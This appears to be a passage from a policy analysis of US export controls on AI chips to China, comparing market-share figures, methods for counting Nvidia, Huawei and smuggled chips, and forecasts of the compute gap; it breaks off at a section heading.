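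Think tanks reuse each other's numbers too. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two companies' product plans and finds that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Feith's piece for the Hudson Institute also puts the gap at 17 times by 2027. The two figures probably come from the same calculation, and even if they don't, both assume that the companies will deliver what they have announced.

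### What the commentators can observe

Brokers talk to managers, suppliers and customers, so they are often well informed about orders and factory capacity. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told The Straits Times that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to South-East Asia, and that buyers like DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Ho also expected model releases to "slow down significantly", but an equity strategist has no special knowledge of training runs. Ivan Su of Morningstar, a financial-services firm, called stalling "an existential risk" for labs without other income. Su is well placed to judge the labs' finances, but this judgement is not an estimate of how likely they are to stall.

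Brokers write for investors, who may have different questions from people reading the news. The day after BIS filed the rule, UBS estimated that it could affect 5% to 10% of AI demand in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Chip Curbs Could Affect Up To 10% Of AI Demand*. That appears to be a share of worldwide demand, so it doesn't mean that China would lose 5% to 10% of its compute. The note was mostly about what the rule meant for chip stocks. Banks also earn fees when companies raise money, which gives them a reason not to be too pessimistic about a sector where many companies are preparing to go public.

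Consultancies such as Hutong, iiMedia and DGA-Albright Stonebridge sell advice to companies and investors, and dramatic new rules bring them business. They often have excellent contacts but seldom show how they reach their numbers. They are most useful on specifics, such as when Hutong's Sigrid Wang put the price of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system at $8 million, too much for smaller Chinese developers. iiMedia's founder, Zhang Yi, was vaguer. In *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, he called the impact on model development "very evident" but then described pressure that "will" follow, which is a prediction.

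Think tanks tend to publish their reasoning, so outsiders can check it, but many also campaign for a policy. CFR's article argues for keeping the controls. It compares the best chips each country makes, which favours the American side, rather than the chips Chinese labs use, many of which are Nvidia's. The article's policy position may explain that choice, but it is no reason to dismiss the arithmetic.

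Investors in Chinese labs hear a lot from founders and have money at stake. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the new rule and the distillation safeguards together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Chen's widely shared post about the "darkest hour" of Chinese AI models later disappeared from the internet. If pessimistic posts tend to disappear, what remains online will make the industry look more confident than it is. Hindustan Times quotes an unnamed Shanghai-based investor who worries that talent will follow the computing power out of China. This could also be Chen, so readers can't tell whether the two reports quote one investor or two.

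Unnamed insiders are closest to the facts, but their claims are the hardest to check, and analysts can mostly only guess at their motives. Someone at a lab who reports a shortage might be exaggerating to persuade Beijing to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong or to prepare investors for a delayed model, or might be telling the truth about a bad month.

### Harm so far and harm to come

By early December the press had reported several actual disruptions. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. This last report may describe the same events as Ho's remark about suspended deliveries, so the two should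 not count as separate disruptions without further evidence.

All of these concern the future supply of computing power. None shows that a Chinese lab has trained a worse model, and it would be surprising if one did so soon. According to BIS guidance of 1 December, the grace period for some data centres runs until 17 February 2027, so much of the compute that labs were renting in November may still have been running when journalists declared it lost.

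The predictions mostly agree. Nick Patience of the research firm Futurum expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to widen through 2027, until Huawei and others can supply enough chips, and thinks smaller models will suffer much less. Kyle Chan of Brookings also expects a wider gap. He thinks the distillation safeguards will slow interim releases first, because labs use other models' outputs mainly to refine a finished base model, while lost compute will hurt the big training runs behind flagships. This distinction is sensible, but GLM-5.5 doesn't fit it neatly, because it is a flagship and Reuters' source blamed distillation safeguards.

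The forecasters' agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because they all reason from the same premise, that less compute means slower training, and most of them had read the same news. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, told AFP that the effect on firms building AI into their products had been minimal, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need very high-end computing power. The rule could badly hurt a handful of labs while most Chinese companies that use AI notice no effect.

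Chan and Triolo at least say what evidence would settle the question. Chan's test is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the level of leading Western developers.

### Why market shares conflict

Analysts most often cite market share to show that China is escaping its dependence on Nvidia, but published figures for the same year differ widely. IDC's 55% for Nvidia in 2025 is a share of chips shipped. The broker Bernstein measured revenue and found Nvidia and Huawei level at about 40% each of a $20.4 billion market, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. The research firm TrendForce, which covers only high-end chips, forecasts a domestic share near 90% for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's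 *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives IDC's count for the first half of 2026. 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%* reports UBS' forecasts.

| Period | Estimate | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese suppliers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IDC | 55% | 20% | 41% | Chips shipped |
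| 2025 | Bernstein | 40% | 40% | about 58% | Revenue |
| 2025 | TrendForce | – | – | 45% | High-end chips |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | 34% | 28% | 64% | Chips shipped |
| 2026 | Bernstein forecast, no H200 sales | 8% | 55–60% | – | Revenue |
| 2026 | TrendForce forecast | – | – | nearly 90% | High-end chips |
| 2028 | UBS forecast | – | – | 88% | Probably chips shipped |

The difference between units and revenue doesn't fully explain why IDC's and Bernstein's figures disagree. If both are right about 2025, Nvidia earned $8.16 billion from 2.2 million chips, or about $3,700 each, while Huawei earned about $10,000 a chip. $3,700 is implausibly low for an H20, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers purchased only about 1.5 million H20s. IDC's count therefore probably includes many cheaper Nvidia chips, unless IDC or Bernstein is wrong.

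The same question applies to 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May that the company's share in China was zero, and Tom's Hardware notes that it officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese clients in the first half of the year. IDC nevertheless counted 678,000 Nvidia chips. Baptista and Pan note that IDC did not specify which products these were or whether they included smuggled chips.

Shares of compute would look different again. Suppose every Nvidia chip in IDC's 2025 count was an H20 and every Huawei chip an Ascend 910C. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.77, so Nvidia's 2.2 million chips would equal 330,000 H100e and Huawei's 812,000 about 625,000. Nvidia would have shipped 2.7 times as many chips as Huawei but supplied roughly half as much compute. The real mix is unknown, and a fairly small number of smuggled chips could change the result. Nvidia's B200 counts as about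 2.3 H100s under the November rule, so 100,000 of them would raise Nvidia's total compute by more than two-thirds but its unit count by less than 5%.

A country can also have a high domestic share and a severe shortage of chips. If a country that buys 60 foreign chips and 40 of its own loses access to 55 of the foreign ones and makes no more at home, its domestic share rises from 40% to 89%, but it has fewer than half as many chips as before. China is in a better position because its production is growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But in the same report that forecasts an 88% domestic share, UBS predicts that Chinese chip shipments will fall 20% to 30% short of demand in 2027 and 2028 because HBM and manufacturing capacity are scarce, according to 世界新聞網. Hindustan Times cited the 88% share but not the shortfall, just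 before concluding that the American restrictions "won't work for ever". That may be true, but the forecast is compatible with the restrictions working quite well until at least 2028.

### The argument that controls backfire

Critics who think the controls hurt America more than China cite rising shares as their main evidence. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that the controls have promoted Chinese self-reliance instead of paralysing the country's AI sector. The experts it interviewed are less critical. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project says that controls buy time, and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security calls them "still effective" even at current levels of smuggling. The article ends by accepting that Chinese AI development has slowed.

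Critics who say the controls backfired would need to show that China's chip industry is further ahead than it would have been without them, and that this matters more than the compute China lost in the meantime. The first claim is quite plausible, because the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. But Beijing was already spending heavily on semiconductors in 2014, long before these controls, and Rasser doubts that China would have stayed dependent on Western technology in any case. The growth in Huawei's sales since 2022 is therefore the most that the controls could have added to them, unless sales would otherwise have fallen. Chip counts cannot settle the second claim, because it depends on how much weight one gives to near-term losses of compute against longer-term gains in chipmaking.

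Chinese state media make a similar case for a different purpose. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported on 30 November that tighter controls could speed up the switch to domestic chips. In the same article, telecoms expert Xiang Ligang admitted that the gap between the top Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". This admission is more credible because China's government opposes the rule and benefits if Washington thinks it is futile. Xiang pointed to the high cost of building large training clusters, and added that China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable. The admission supports the view that Chinese labs are behind, but not necessarily that the controls are the reason.

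### How earlier verdicts turned out

In spring 2023 Charlie Chai, an analyst at the Shanghai firm 86Research, said that AI companies seemed to see the handicap as "relatively small and manageable". Chai was reporting what they had said while they could still buy the H800. The assessment has proved largely accurate for the rule then in force, since DeepSeek later used H800s to produce a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best. But it was reliable as a forecast about export controls in general for only about six months, until BIS banned the chip.

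In the same Asia Financial article, Cade Daniel, a software engineer at the American company Anyscale, said the restriction would have had much more impact if the industry still expected models to keep growing. His comment has held up less well than the previous one, because models did keep growing. GLM-5.5, for example, is planned to have three trillion parameters.

The investment bank Jefferies was more pessimistic about China in 2024. "China's gap with the US would at least stay, if not expand," its analysts wrote after a call with industry experts, according to Quartz. China was still behind in late 2026, so the forecast was correct if it meant only that some gap would remain. If it meant that the gap would not shrink, it looks doubtful, because DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 and Hindustan Times reports that Chinese labs have been only around six months behind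 for some time. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it gave no date and no measure of the gap.

In August 2025, a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, reached the opposite verdict, taking the success of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 as proof that the controls were counterproductive. Z.ai is now reportedly one of the labs running late, but the argument was weak even at the time. The piece offered no counterfactual, and part of its evidence was that the model ran on only eight H20s, which reflects the hardware needed for inference, not the compute Z.ai needed for training.

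UBS changed its emphasis within a year. In January 2026 one of its analysts said there was no need to worry too much about a lack of compute holding back Chinese AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *分析：大陸算力國產化 H200晶片放行不影響趨勢*. By November the bank was forecasting the chip shortfall for the next two years. Between those statements, Beijing kept out most H200s and Washington restricted overseas rentals.

Forecasts of market share are easier to score, and several missed by a wide margin. In 2025 IDC expected Chinese suppliers to take more than half of that year's market, but later counted 41%. TrendForce came closer, forecasting 40% against its own later figure of 45%, but then raised its forecast for 2026 from about 50% to nearly 90% in eight months. Bernstein predicted in July 2025 that Nvidia would have 54% of that year's market and Huawei 28%, according to Liberal.gr's *Κίνα: Έλλειμμα 2,5 δισ. δολαρίων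 στα AI chips* (2025). Six months later it put each at 40%. It had also expected a market of $36 billion, but later reported $20.4 billion. These firms were forecasting only months ahead, which is a reason to treat UBS' forecast of 88% for 2028 as a guess about future policy as much as about chips.

Headlines can change even faster. On 15 September, the Associated Press reported in the headline of *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China "closes the technology gap with the U.S." By 27 November, the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was a warning about a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, because the first was about existing models and the second was about models that did not yet exist.

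## Counting chips sold to China and made in China

Market shares are only as accurate as the chip counts behind them, and firms such as IDC rarely show how they count. Several research groups do publish their methods. They estimate the number of foreign chips from the seller's revenue, but start from the parts for Huawei's chips because there are no comparable accounts for them.

### Dividing revenue by price

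Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips it sold. To estimate that number, Epoch AI splits the revenue among Nvidia's products, using what executives have told investors about the mix, and divides each product's revenue by an estimated price. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* includes this figure for the A800 in the first quarter of 2023:

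$351 million ÷ $12,000 = 29,250 chips

At 0.315 of an H100 each, those chips come to about 9,200 H100e.

Prices are the least certain part of the estimate, because Epoch AI has to piece them together from press reports and analysts' estimates. It uses $10,000 to $13,000 for an H20 in 2025. At those prices, the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April that year comes to between 354,000 and 460,000 chips, or 53,000 to 69,000 H100 equivalents.

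ChinaTalk adds up such estimates for every legal purchase since 2020 and gets just over 460,000 H100e. H20s make up nearly half of the total and H800s a quarter. The rest is mostly A100s and A800s, plus about 22,000 H100e of MI308Xs from Nvidia's rival AMD. ChinaTalk's 90% interval runs from 395,000 to 570,000, which is narrow for this field; the top of its interval for smuggled chips is seven times the bottom.

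The interval is narrow mainly because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so analysts don't have to guess how many went there. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls, so analysts have to guess China's share. Nvidia's own figures partly support the revenue method. Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million (8% too high) and 2.54 million (15% too low). Huang's figures exclude China, so they don't confirm the estimates of chips sold there.

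ChinaTalk's interval may still be too narrow. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 MI308Xs in total, but AMD shipped 160,000 AI chips to China in 2025 alone, according to IDC's count in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If all of those were MI308Xs, legal imports would rise to about 545,000 H100e, close to the top of the interval. However, IDC's count may include weaker AMD products.

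ChinaTalk's total also leaves out the H200. Legis1's account of a House hearing in July 2026 reports the first official confirmation that H200 shipments to China had begun. Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. At $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, the 2025 price range Epoch AI uses for this generation, that would be 80,000 to 109,000 chips, or the same number of H100e. That one quarter would add about a fifth to the total, though many of these chips may still be in Hong Kong.

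### Counting the parts of a Chinese chip

Some Chinese companies publish enough sales data for analysts to count their chips directly. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported selling 117,436 units in 2025, including small chips for cameras and similar devices. Epoch AI estimates from the small chips' tiny revenue that they made up about 7,200 of those units. That leaves some 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, or roughly 29,000 H100 equivalents.

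Huawei discloses no such figures, so analysts work out how many chips its parts would allow. An Ascend 910C has two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of HBM. The scarcer part sets the limit:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work.

Huawei's two sources of dies have been SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls.

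SMIC's output depends on how many wafers it gives to Ascends and how many dies on each wafer work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is much more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%. The formula also helps to explain why Huawei made the dies in its new Ascend 950 smaller than those in the 910C, at about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. At that defect rate, the yield would rise from 18% to 35%. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce about three times as many good ones.

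*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, cites estimated yields of 5% to 20% for Huawei's Ascend chips, against a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Huawei estimates predate the Ascend 950, so they are probably too low for Huawei's current production.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been scarcer than dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Most came from Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. The analysts put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips and think that the supply of dies from SMIC and TSMC would have allowed considerably more.

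Patel and colleagues also expected output to fall sharply in 2026, because foreign HBM would run out and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That forecast has failed, as IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026 alone. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed a chip around one anyway, and forecasts based on counting parts can be badly wrong when a manufacturer changes its design.

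### What teardowns can establish

In a teardown, engineers open a finished chip and identify who made each part. According to IFP, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip up to October 2025 had found TSMC dies and Korean HBM. Teardowns are the most direct evidence of where the parts came from, but they cover too few chips to show what share of production used foreign parts.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the share could have been very high. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 and 2025 Huawei made 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each, for a total of 1.9 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million dies, still fewer than it got from TSMC. SMIC probably made some of the dies Huawei used, and Patel and colleagues think it made a lot. But Huawei could have reached these totals without any processor dies made in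 China, so the totals are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's model of Huawei's 2026 production treats each source of memory separately and assigns it to the chip that can use it, as the table shows. The last two columns use Epoch AI's conversion to H100e.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
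| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

For the 910C figure, Epoch AI starts from the 13 million stockpiled stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Earlier production used about 7.6 million, allowing for a packaging yield of 80%, which leaves 2.8 million. At eight stacks per chip and the same yield, that is enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 because some production in 2025 used smuggled HBM instead of the stockpile. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two memory distributors, and describes the result as highly speculative.

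Epoch AI bases its estimate of Chinese HBM on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026. It assumes that CXMT will reach 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of chips with Chinese HBM by three-quarters. Both are sensible, but if they were wrong, Huawei could make nearly a million 950DTs with Chinese memory, and its total would rise to about 1.24 million H100e.

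The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report on Huawei's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half the chips in that total also come from Huawei's plans.

Two other figures suggest that Epoch AI's 1.5 million may be a little high. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more, to reach that total. It could do so, since the 950DT was only due late in the year. Huawei also expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, which is $8,000 per chip if spread over 1.5 million. Cambricon got about $8,500 in 2025 for a chip with less than half the computing power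 of the average Ascend in the table. Huawei may be selling cheaply or keeping many chips for its own data centres, but it may also be making fewer than Epoch AI thinks.

None of this would change the comparison with Nvidia much. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be 3.8% of that total, or 6% at most using the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. The number of Ascend chips would nearly double from 2025, but their combined compute would grow by about two-thirds, because the 950 is rated slower than the 910C.

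### Similar percentages from different numbers

IFP's forecast for 2026, published in October 2025, is lower. It puts Huawei's production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (a unit like the H100e but based on Nvidia's B300) and American production at 6.89 million, so Huawei's share is 0.9% to 2.3%. The low end of the range is SemiAnalysis's forecast, which predicts a fall in output, and the high end is Bloomberg's, so the range is not a confidence interval.

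Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) used scenarios instead, with Huawei making one million chips in 2026 in the median scenario and two million in the aggressive one. The table converts IFP's figures at IFP's own rate of about 3.8 H100e per B300, and CFR's chip counts at Epoch AI's rates for each Ascend chip.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output in H100e | Compared with | Huawei's share |
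|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, lower forecast | 235,000 | All US chip designers | 0.9% |
| IFP, higher forecast | 606,000 | All US chip designers | 2.3% |
| CFR, median | 650,000 | Nvidia | about 2% |
| CFR, aggressive | 1,300,000 | Nvidia | about 4% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | Nvidia | 3.8% |

IFP's American total includes Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia. IFP assumes that Nvidia makes 63% of the total, or 4.34 million B300-equivalents. IFP's higher forecast for Huawei is 3.7% of that Nvidia figure, almost the same as Epoch AI's percentage. But Epoch AI expects about 45% more compute from Huawei than IFP's higher forecast, and about 40% more from Nvidia. The percentages are close because Epoch AI's figures for both companies are larger by similar proportions, so their agreement doesn't confirm either organization's forecasts.

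In December 2025, CFR's McGuire treated 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips for that year as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. Epoch AI's best estimate is now also about 800,000, and IDC's count is 812,000. CFR's argument that Huawei is far behind holds even at that level, because CFR calculated that 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025.

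### The official figure of 200,000

The Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler gave a much lower number in June 2025. He told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) described this as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make.

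The figure of 200,000 is almost certainly too low to cover all the Ascend chips that Huawei finished in 2025. Epoch AI estimated 800,000, and Bernstein's estimate of 700,000 and IDC's count are both close to that. Epoch AI's estimate draws heavily on SemiAnalysis, so the two shouldn't count as separate estimates.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. That can't be literally true, because IFP cites a projection that CXMT would make 40,000 HBM stacks in 2025, enough for only 5,000 910Cs. The department may instead have counted chips with Chinese processor dies and memory from anywhere. 200,000 910Cs would then need 400,000 good dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make roughly 2.5 million in 2025, so the department must still have expected much lower output from SMIC than they did.

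Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but also warned Congress that China was catching up quickly, which suggests that the estimate wasn't purely self-serving. Without the department's definition, nobody can tell whether it counted more narrowly or made a mistake. The distinction between Chinese-made chips and those with TSMC dies and Samsung memory matters because both add to China's compute, but Huawei can't keep making the second kind once the stockpiles of those parts are gone.

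### From paper speed to useful compute

On paper, a 910C has 79% of an H100's speed, but CFR reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed 60% as well as one. If the 950 fell short of its specifications by the same proportion, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 670,000 H100e, or 2.9% of Nvidia's.

Software can make a larger difference than that. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably lose more of their theoretical speed. But Chinese labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to improve Huawei's software, so a correction factor measured in 2025 may not hold in 2027.

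Huawei compares better in other units. By memory bandwidth, the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would equal about 1.15 million H100s, or nearly 6% of Nvidia's output. The comparison also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate, while the H100 and the 910C cannot. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if developers stick to 8-bit arithmetic, and 49 times as much from the same chips if they make full use of 4-bit arithmetic.

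Counting only Huawei understates Chinese production. ChinaTalk estimates that nine smaller makers have sold the equivalent of about 204,000 H100s, compared with Huawei's 701,000. Alibaba's T-Head is the largest of the nine by compute, followed by Cambricon. These counts are rough. ChinaTalk puts Cambricon's total at 170,000 chips, while Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 135,000. Bernstein, as cited by IFP, estimates that the smaller companies produce half as much as Huawei, compared with 29% in ChinaTalk's estimate.

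Adding them would raise China's output in 2026 to between 1.1 million and 1.3 million H100e, but a fair comparison would then have to include Google, Amazon and AMD on the American side. If Nvidia's 23 million H100e are 63% of American output, the American total is about 36 million. China's output would be between 3% and 4% of that, about the same as Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's.

### What the counts imply about memory and tool controls

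The counts are also relevant to the restrictions on selling HBM and chipmaking machines to China, which are separate from the ban on finished chips. In the boldest estimate for HBM, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000, if it had enough HBM for every die that China's advanced factories could produce.

That is better read as an upper limit than as the effect of the memory controls. It assumes all of SMIC's advanced capacity goes to Ascends, leaving none for phones. The chips would also need 40 million stacks of HBM. At 16 gigabytes each, that is about 17% of the world supply TrendForce forecast for 2026, when even Nvidia is short of memory. Without the controls, Huawei would have bought far more HBM than it can now, but probably not that much.

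Still, there is good evidence that the memory controls hurt. Huawei put slower memory in half of its 2026 chips, which it would be unlikely to do if HBM were plentiful. Patel and colleagues also note that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography, the step that prints circuits on wafers. The damage came late, however, because Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the last month before enforcement. At Epoch AI's packaging yield, that was enough for 700,000 910Cs, most of a year's production.

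The controls on chipmaking tools mainly affect the quality of each chip. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects chip quality to matter more as Chinese memory production grows. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, which gives Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total compute. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and nine times as much compute per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much total compute.

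The memory gap is due partly to the ban on HBM sales and partly to the tool controls, because CXMT needs restricted tools to make its own HBM. How long CXMT's difficulties will last is disputed. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes CXMT as one generation behind the leading Korean memory maker, while Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind. Even if Futurum is right about the technology, CXMT still has to produce it in volume. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100e, less than a fifth of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028.

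These production gaps do not by themselves show that the controls work, because they include no estimate of what Huawei would have made without the controls. Some advocates still treat them as proof. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, cited IFP's range, whose lower end was by then out of date, and argued that the controls are keeping Huawei from catching Nvidia. Feith's best example, the effort to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, began in 2019, three years before the October 2022 package. Part of Huawei's disadvantage therefore comes from that earlier restriction, and comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's cannot separate its effect from that of the 2022 package.

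## Estimating smuggled chips from court cases, market reports and customs records

Counts of legal sales and Chinese production leave out Nvidia chips that reach China in breach of the controls. Researchers estimate the number of these chips from court cases, newspaper investigations, sellers' advertisements and trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate covers chips physically in China and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

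Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts from diversion, in which someone redirects chips sold to a permitted buyer to a prohibited one. The other starts from resale on China's grey market, where sellers can advertise fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should agree.

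### Scaling up from known cases

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI compiled 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two of the cases account for nearly 90% of the compute. In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) over servers worth $2.5 billion, although the indictment doesn't name the company, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to 141,000 H100e.

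The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 amount to 111,000 H100e, assuming most are from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation. But chips missing from an inventory aren't necessarily in China, and Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing.

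The Supermicro figure is also uncertain. The indictment specifically places $510 million of servers in China, though prosecutors allege that most of the rest went there too. Counting only $510 million for Supermicro and leaving out Megaspeed gives about 59,000 H100e for the whole list. Epoch AI accounts for these doubts by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, along with between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It then lowers the estimates for all the cases by about a fifth to account for inaccurate reporting.

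The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that has come to light. Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The midpoints of its ranges give a rough version, with Supermicro first, then Megaspeed and the ten smaller cases:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 611,000 H100e

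The full simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The table repeats the rough calculation with different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,528,000 |
| 25% | 611,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for this number in the main text, but a range of 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are almost identical, at 25% and 24.5%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate of the total. But using 80% instead of 60% as the upper bound reduces the low end of the estimated total by a quarter.

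The 25% detection estimate comes partly from research on other crimes, which puts the rate at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

The detection rate also probably varies between cases. Large schemes leave more invoices and involve more people, so investigators probably find a larger share of them. If they had found half of the compute in large schemes like the two above and a quarter of the rest, the rough total would drop from 611,000 to 354,000. However, charges can take a long time to become public. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the main customer in the Supermicro case long before the indictment appeared, so other cases from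 2025 may still be under investigation.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. The diversion estimate alone doesn't justify that much confidence, because its median and interval imply roughly a one-in-five chance of a lower figure. At a detection rate of 80%, the rough total is below the 282,000 in the original allegations, because the deductions for doubtful claims are larger than the addition for undiscovered smuggling.

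### Multiplying sellers by sales

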